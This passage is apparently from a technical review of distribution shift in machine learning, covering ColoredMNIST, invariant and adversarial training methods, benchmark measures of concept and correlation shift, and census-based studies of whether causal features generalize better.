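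They then alternate between two steps. First, they search for the environment where the current classifier does worst, among all those that fit both the training data and the diagram. Then they retrain the classifier to minimize its highest error over the environments found so far. In their run on ColoredMNIST, the first environment had a nearly perfect link between green and label 1, and the retrained classifier learned to use that link. Its error in the next environment, where the link was reversed, was close to 100%. After training on both, the classifier relied on the digit, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible.

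The same search gave worst-case errors of about 95% for ERM, 90% for worst-case training over the two original environments, and 65% for IRM. These are errors in the worst environment that the diagram allows, which can be slightly more extreme than a flip rate of 0.9. Extending the accuracies from the 2019 experiment in a straight line to a flip rate of 1 gives IRM an error of about 34%, so the IRM network in this comparison performed much worse than the one Arjovsky and colleagues reported.

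Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that the comparison is not direct, because the other methods cannot use the diagram. On this dataset, the diagram shows which feature is unstable, which is what IRM tries to find out. Someone who knows that could turn the images grey, and a classifier trained on grey images had the same worst-case error of 25%.

The diagram is more useful where no such simple fix exists. In one of their simulations, a predictor based on the direct causes of the label is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. Another predictor uses an effect of the label and is wrong only 3% to 5% of the time, because the mechanism behind that effect is stable. Their procedure finds the second predictor, which a rule that allows only causes would exclude.

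### Inferring what the image does not show

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, replace the specific diagram with a more general assumption. They suppose that a hidden variable U affects both the input and the label, and divide prediction into two steps. Abduction infers U from the input, and deduction predicts the label from the input and U. Deduction must stay the same across environments, although abduction may change.

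For ColoredMNIST, U can record whether the second step of the recipe flipped the label. The digit and U determine the label in every environment, so deduction is stable. All of the concept shift is in abduction, because the probability that the label was flipped, given the image, varies between environments. For a green 7, it is 57% in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 4% in the test environment.

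The training data determine only the combined prediction, which can be divided between the two steps in many ways. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim search over these divisions. They start with a fixed, pretrained network that turns each image into a vector, and assume that both steps depend linearly on this vector. A "representation transplant" is a linear operation that changes the part of the vector used for abduction and keeps the part used for deduction the same. Applying it to training images simulates data from a new environment. As in the earlier method, an adversary searches for the simulated environment where the classifier performs worst, and the classifier is then retrained. One penalty discourages the adversary from choosing environments that contradict the training labels, and another discourages transplants between training environments that produce vectors far from those of any real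 image.

The guarantee for this procedure requires unlimited data and a perfect search at every step. It also requires that transplanted images correspond to possible images in the test environment, which nobody can check without data from that environment.

With training-environment validation, the classifier scored 76% on the reversed colours, while ERM, IRM, V-REx, Mixup and two other baselines scored about 10%. This selection method favours networks that follow colour, so a method can reach 76% only if it produces few such networks, or none. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a similar score from test-environment validation would be.

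A score of 76% is slightly above the 75% ceiling for invariant predictors. Sampling error in the test labels could account for part of the excess. A classifier that went against the colour on about 7% of the images and followed shape perfectly on the rest would also score 76%. Earlier, a score above 75% seemed to point to influence from the test data, but here it could also come from the adversary, which can create environments with reversed colours during training. Accuracy in the second training environment would help to show whether the classifier uses colour in reverse, since it should be below 75% if so.

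### What a high score shows

*Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), a paper about alternatives to the usual way of computing gradients, includes a test in the style of ColoredMNIST. Colour matches the label on 85% of the training images and 15% of the test images. Ordinary training scored 82.8% on the test images, higher than any other method in this section. The scores are not comparable, however, because this test has only one training environment and noise-free labels, which means that the data contain no concept shift and the highest possible accuracy is 100%.

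The newer methods are most directly comparable under leave-one-out validation on DomainBed's dataset, where learned recolouring scored 63.5% on the reversed colours and Feature Matching Intervention scored 57.9%. ERM scored 10.0% in both studies. The 6-point difference is not good evidence for either method, since the second score has an uncertainty of 4.7 points and Li and Xie did not search over settings. The methods differ much more clearly in the other two test environments. With a test flip rate of 0.1, recolouring scored 73.7% and Feature Matching Intervention 27.0%. Recolouring assumes that colour is irrelevant to the digit, which is true in all three environments, whereas Feature Matching Intervention requires colour to be the dominant cue, which is true in only one.

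A method that always discarded colour would do well on every version of this test, so the test cannot show whether a method can tell a harmful colour from a useful one. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) examines this with two kinds of Colored MNIST data. In the first, the label depends only on whether the digit is odd or even, and colour is spurious. In the second, colour itself affects the label. Forcing a method to make the same prediction for a red digit and its green copy would help with the first kind but discard useful information in the second. The paper compares each method's accuracy with the best possible accuracy in each test environment, including environments where the colour effect is reversed or absent. Its own method models the variation between environments instead of removing everything that varies, and came closest to the best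 possible accuracy on both kinds of data.

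## Whether natural datasets show the same shift

ColoredMNIST has concept shift because the digit doesn't fully determine the label and the colour follows the label even when the label is wrong. A natural dataset would shift in the same way if its inputs left the label uncertain and contained a cue that followed the label more closely in some environments than in others. Researchers disagree about how common this is, partly because they disagree about where labels come from.

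### Whether the label causes the input

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues hold that P(Y|X) often varies when the label causes the input. Their view rests on the idea that a causal system consists of separate mechanisms, and that one can change while the others stay the same. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, trace this idea to a 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf. When a disease causes symptoms, the mechanisms are P(Y), how common the disease is, and P(X|Y), which symptoms it produces. P(Y|X) depends on both, so it usually changes when either does, as at the two flu clinics. When the input causes the label, P(Y|X) is itself a mechanism and can stay the same while P(X) changes.

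Ordinary training should do well on photographs because their labels usually come from people looking at the finished pictures, as Eric argues in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues. On this view, photographs would be a problem if the label came from the object itself, such as a cow, which exists before the picture is taken. Irma's X-rays are an exception because their labels come from biopsies, not from people looking at the images.

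The direction of causation probably matters less than how much the input reveals about the label. Even if the label caused the image in MNIST, a clearly written 7 is a 7 in every environment. When someone labels blurred photographs, the image causes the label, but the person may guess from the background, and P(Y|X) then depends on their guessing habits. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference between kinds of data in these terms. Pixels and words usually contain most of the information needed to predict the label, while a row in a table of patients leaves out things like lifestyle and social conditions, which vary from place to place and affect who falls ill.

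Medical images can have both an uncertain label and a cue that depends on it. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Sanmi Koyejo describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model picked up on the tube. The tube depends on the diagnosis much as the colour in ColoredMNIST depends on the label.

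An example with invented numbers shows how this changes P(Y|X). Suppose a lung looks ambiguous, so that the lung alone gives a 50% chance of collapse. In the hospital's archive, 80% of the images of collapsed lungs show a tube, and so do 5% of the others. An ambiguous image without a tube then has odds of collapse of 0.2 to 0.95, or a 17% chance. In an emergency room where nobody has been treated yet, the absence of a tube gives no information about collapse, so the same image has a 50% chance. A model that had learned the archive perfectly would therefore miss many collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

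### Measuring the shift in image benchmarks

To measure shifts in real images, Ye and colleagues first train a network to distinguish the training environment from the test environment. One part reduces each image to eight numbers, and a second part predicts the environment from those numbers and the image's label. Including the label lets the network detect a feature that is equally common in both environments but occurs with different labels in each. They sample each label equally often so that the network can't use a difference in P(Y) to predict the environment.

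They then estimate how densely the images of each environment fill the space of those eight numbers. Diversity shift is half the total difference in density over the regions that only one environment occupies. In regions that both environments occupy, they compare the label probabilities using the formula for correlation shift given earlier. The table shows some of their results. Both measures should lie between 0 and 1.

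| Dataset | What distinguishes the environments | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Styles of picture | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ColoredMNIST | Colour flip rate | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA, rearranged | Link between hair colour and gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
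| NICO, rearranged | Link between object and background | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A second collection of ImageNet photographs | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The four datasets at the top are standard benchmarks whose environments nobody designed around a spurious feature, and none shows any correlation shift. CelebA and NICO do, but Ye and colleagues divided those photographs into environments specifically to imitate ColoredMNIST, so they are not evidence that such shifts arise naturally. (The value of 1.07 for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum and has an error of 0.80.)

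ImageNet-V2 is the one apparent exception. Its correlation shift is nearly as large as ColoredMNIST's, even though people can hardly see how it differs from the original ImageNet. But the method estimates a separate density for each class, and ImageNet-V2 has only about ten images per class, so chance alone could make the densities differ. In a control, two samples from one distribution gave a correlation shift of 0.00, but this is evidence against chance as the explanation only if the control had similarly few images per class.

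For ColoredMNIST one can compare the estimates with exact values. Ye and colleagues used a training flip rate of 0.1 and several test rates:

| Test flip rate | Estimated correlation shift | Exact value for colour alone | Exact value for colour and shape together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
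| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The exact values assume the usual 25% label noise. The estimates are close to the last column, which suggests that the eight numbers encoded both colour and shape. If so, the method was measuring something very close to the change in P(Y|X). But a network may not encode both. The smallest network gave values around 0.8 in a similar test, as if it had encoded only colour. On photographs, if a network encoded only the background, the method would indicate a correlation shift even if every picture determined its label.

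A correlation shift of 0.00 for PACS does not establish that sketches and photographs share the same P(Y|X). The formula compares label probabilities only where the environments overlap, and a dataset with a diversity shift near 1 has almost no overlap.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual comparison is not well defined in such cases. If the photograph environment contains no sketches, then P(label | this sketch) in that environment could be any number without contradicting the data, so an average of such numbers over the sketches is arbitrary. They instead compare nearby inputs rather than identical ones. They pair inputs from the two environments to minimize the total distance between partners, with an extra term that spreads the pairing out a little and makes it unique. Concept shift is then the average difference in label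 probabilities between partners.

This makes concept shift measurable, but the result depends on how one measures distance. In ColoredMNIST with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and without the extra term, 60% of the images have a partner with the same shape class and colour, and the label probabilities within these pairs differ by 0.71. The remaining 40% need a partner of another kind. If a green 7 counts as nearest to a red 7, the label probabilities in these pairs happen to be equal, and the total concept shift is 0.43. If distance is measured pixel by pixel, however, a red 3 is usually nearer to a red 7 than a green 7 is, because a green digit lies in a different channel. The label probabilities in those pairs differ by 0.93, and the total is 0.80. Choosing a distance for sketches and photographs therefore means deciding in advance which differences between images matter.

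Some benchmark designers regard concept shift as a flaw. *NICO++* (2023) introduces a larger collection in the style of NICO and compares it on both kinds of shift with eight other benchmarks, including PACS and two sets from WILDS, a suite of datasets with natural shifts. The new collection has the lowest concept shift and the highest covariate shift of the nine, which the paper presents as an advantage. This makes sense for a test of whether a model recognizes familiar objects in new surroundings, but success on such a test requires different things from success on ColoredMNIST.

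### Reversing the background in photographs

The rearranged NICO photographs come closest to testing the cows and camels example. The task is to tell animals from vehicles. In training, nearly all the animals are in forests or on grass and nearly all the vehicles are on snow or beaches, with 120 exceptions among 3,280 pictures. In the test set, 90% of the pictures have the backgrounds reversed. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Most of the blond people in the training pictures are women and most of the others are men, while the test set has equal numbers of each combination of hair color and gender.

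The table gives accuracy in percent. The cue is the colour, the background or the person's gender.

| | ColoredMNIST | NICO | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue alone, two training environments | 80 and 90 | 98 and 95 | 96 and 92 |
| Cue alone, test | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| ERM, test | 29.9 | 72.1 | 87.2 |
| IRM, test | 60.2 | 73.3 | 85.4 |
| V-REx, test | 56.3 | 71.5 | 87.3 |
| GroupDRO, test | 32.5 | 71.0 | 87.5 |

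Ye and colleagues used the test environment to select models for ColoredMNIST and CelebA, and a separate set with balanced backgrounds for NICO. They conclude that current methods are still vulnerable to spurious correlations, since IRM's large lead on ColoredMNIST disappears on photographs.

ERM reached 72% on NICO, where a network that used only the background would have scored 10%, even though the background is a better guide in training than the colour in ColoredMNIST and reverses just as completely. Pretraining cannot explain this, because Ye and colleagues trained the NICO networks from scratch, as ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles. A likelier reason is that a clear picture of a truck on grass is a picture of a truck in every environment, so a network can fit the 120 exceptions by recognizing the object without losing accuracy on the other pictures. In ColoredMNIST,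 following the digit instead of the colour lowers training accuracy. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two experiments also used different selection rules and different kinds of network.

If it is right, these photographs test for reliance on a shortcut but not for concept shift. IRM's penalty would help little, because the network has too few examples of trucks on grass.

Zhou and colleagues group CelebA and Waterbirds with ColoredMNIST because a single simple cue shifts strongly in all three, which they expect to favour methods that compare groups or averages. They contrast these datasets with most of DomainBed, where the shifts are subtler and involve many factors. This division is useful for choosing a method to try, but datasets in the same group can differ in whether P(Y|X) changes.

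### When a benchmark can reveal a shortcut

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on the shifted data. The two accuracies fall near a rising line when plotted against each other, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Some researchers take this as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that it is a sign of unsuitable benchmarks.

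Their argument depends on how much the cue must shift before relying on it does harm. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group, a test is informative if the cue's correlation with the label reverses outside the training data or the cue becomes sufficiently noisy; one of the two must happen.

ColoredMNIST shows why a small change is not enough. Imagine a set of models that follow colour on some fraction of the images, chosen at random, and shape on the rest. On the pooled training data, accuracy rises from 75% for a model that never follows colour to 85% for one that always does. What happens in the test depends on the flip rate there:

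| Test flip rate | Accuracy using only shape | Accuracy using only colour | As training accuracy rises, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 80% | rises |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | stays the same |
| 0.4 | 75% | 60% | falls |
| 0.9 | 75% | 10% | falls steeply |

At a test rate of 0.2, colour is less reliable than in the pool and P(Y|X) has changed, but the models that rely most on colour still score highest. A researcher who saw only this test would conclude that colour does no harm. At 0.4, colour still matches the label more often than not, so the correlation has not reversed, but each point gained in training comes with a loss of 1.5 points in the test. At 0.9, the loss is 6.5 points.

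Salaudeen and colleagues checked leading benchmarks for the rising line and found it in most of them. According to Stanford HAI, these included several image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. They also examined Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text too. They list a few datasets that meet their conditions and suggest looking for more where an outside event, such as a pandemic, has broken an old correlation.

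This changes how to read the many studies in which ERM did as well as any other method. If the shift in a benchmark leaves the shortcut useful, a method that removes the shortcut will score lower than ERM because it works as intended. A benchmark that fails the test because its cues stay helpful can still be useful, for example to a hospital that wants to know how a model will do at a similar hospital. Natural shifts can also be difficult. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that on WILDS, performance still drops sharply even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

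An upward trend in average accuracy can also hide a downward trend on some of the test examples. Suppose 80% of the test pictures show cows on grass and 20% show cows on sand. A model that relies more on the grass might gain 5 points on the first group and lose 15 on the second, which would raise its average by 1 point. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in widely used benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the test examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Some of the subsets it found contained more than half of the test set.

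Any search of this kind will turn up some examples by luck, since every large test set contains pictures that good models happen to get wrong. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the subsets are large and their contents are related in meaning. A falling line shows that better models rely on something harmful, but it doesn't show that P(Y|X) has changed, since the noise-free version of ColoredMNIST would produce one too.

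### Tables of real records

The clearest evidence for natural changes in P(Y|X) comes from tabular data about people and traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues used five such datasets, three of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They trained 22 kinds of model on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another, using more than 86,000 configurations.

To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method that divides the drop into a part due to P(X) and a part due to P(Y|X). The method weights records using a classifier that predicts which place a record comes from, so that records common in both places count most and records typical of only one count little. It then compares the model's accuracy on these shared inputs under each place's labels. Because the inputs are the same, any difference is due to P(Y|X). The table gives the results for the seven shifts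 they selected, using XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. R² measures how closely the accuracies of all the models in the two places fit a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Data and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
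| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues created the last shift artificially by changing the mix of ages within California, because they had trouble finding natural shifts that were mainly in P(X). They looked at 169 pairs of places or years between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, though their introduction gives the figure as 80%. The rising line also fits the two shifts that were mostly in P(X) far better than the other shifts, as measured by R².

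The same division can be computed exactly on ColoredMNIST. The accuracy of a model that uses only colour drops from 85% on the pooled training data to 10% on the test data. On the shared inputs it would score 79% with the training labels and 14% with the test labels, so the change in P(Y|X) accounts for 87% of the drop. This is very close to the value for income in California and Puerto Rico, so by this measure ColoredMNIST is more like census records than photographs. In the noise-free version, accuracy drops by the same 75 points, but none of the drop is due to P(Y|X).

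The resemblance to ColoredMNIST is only partial. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that P(Y|X) changes in their tables because of missing information. Two people with the same age, schooling and occupation have different chances of earning over $50,000 in California and in Puerto Rico, because the economies differ and the table has no column for that. They found the largest differences among college-educated people in fields like management, business and education. Every column's relation to income may have shifted, so there may be no column like colour that a model could discard to leave a stable feature like shape.

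If so, the remedy also differs. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend collecting the missing variables or some labeled records from the new place, and they report that even a small validation set from there helps a great deal. None of the methods they compared was reliably best, and the ranking changed from one shift to the next. The division itself depends on how one defines the shared inputs, and it cannot distinguish a missing variable from a spurious feature.

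### Whether causal features travel better

Invariance methods would be more useful on such tables if some columns had a stable relation to the label. The label's direct causes are the natural candidates. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly influence the outcome, trained models on those alone, and compared them with models trained on all the features.

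The models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models in every task, both where they had been trained and in new places. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to new places. Methods designed to find causal or invariant predictors did no better than ordinary training on the causal features. Algorithms that choose the causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the hand-picked ones. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners might as well use all the available features.

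Machlanski and colleagues interpret this result differently. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how far each feature's relation to the label shifts, for the three datasets where the causal models lagged most. The relation shifted most for many of the features listed as causes, and hardly shifted for many of the others. The listed causes with the largest shifts included place of birth and race for income, and age and two kinds of disability for public health coverage. Machlanski and colleagues argue that either some of the listed causes were not causes, or unrecorded variables were interfering. In both cases the comparison did not test the theory, which guarantees stability only when the model has all the causes.

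This is a fair defence of the theory, but most of the practical point still holds, because records of people rarely contain every cause of anything, as Machlanski and colleagues say themselves. Their evidence also doesn't establish concept shift in the strict sense, since they measure one feature at a time. The relation between age and health coverage can change between states just because older people in those states differ in other ways, even if P(Y|X) for the whole record stays the same.

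They add a simulation in which causal features do win. The label is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise with variance 1

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 in the test, a model that uses everything does better. If s is −1, the model that uses only x does better. One can work out where the lead changes hands. Let V be the variance of b·r, and suppose r is independent of x. The full model has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²V, and the causal model has 1 + s²V. They are equal at s = 0.5, so the link between r and the label must lose half its strength before ignoring r pays off. (In the equation r helps to produce y, so calling r non-causal is a matter of labeling. What the simulation tests is whether a feature's link to the label reverses.)

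That threshold corresponds to the 0.25 flip rate in ColoredMNIST. In both cases, an unstable feature is worth using until it has changed a lot. Few features in the tables Nastl and Hardt studied apparently change that much, which would explain why using every feature worked best there. Their finding is compatible with the large changes in P(Y|X) that Liu, Wang and colleagues found on some of the same census data, because when the same feature values predict a different outcome in a new place, every model loses accuracy and removing features doesn't restore it.

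### Large pretrained models

Models trained on very large collections of images and text could in principle avoid the problem, because their training data will include cows on beaches. The evidence so far is indirect. The losses that Gairola and colleagues measured for objects shown next to things they rarely appear with are much smaller than those on ColoredMNIST. But a cow next to a clock is still clearly a cow, so these losses indicate reliance on context, not a change in P(Y|X).

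Stanford HAI's article concludes from Civil Comments that language models also need tests for spurious correlations, but such tests are hard to design. In ColoredMNIST the flip rates in training are known exactly, so a score of 10% on the reversed colours can reasonably be explained only by the model's reliance on colour. For a model trained on two billion captioned images, nobody has counted how many of the cows stood on grass. A test can put cows on sand and measure the loss of accuracy, but it cannot measure how far the correlation between background and label has shifted from the training data. Testing a large model for concept shift also requires pictures or texts that leave the label in some doubt, such as an ambiguous lung image rather than a clear photograph of a cow.
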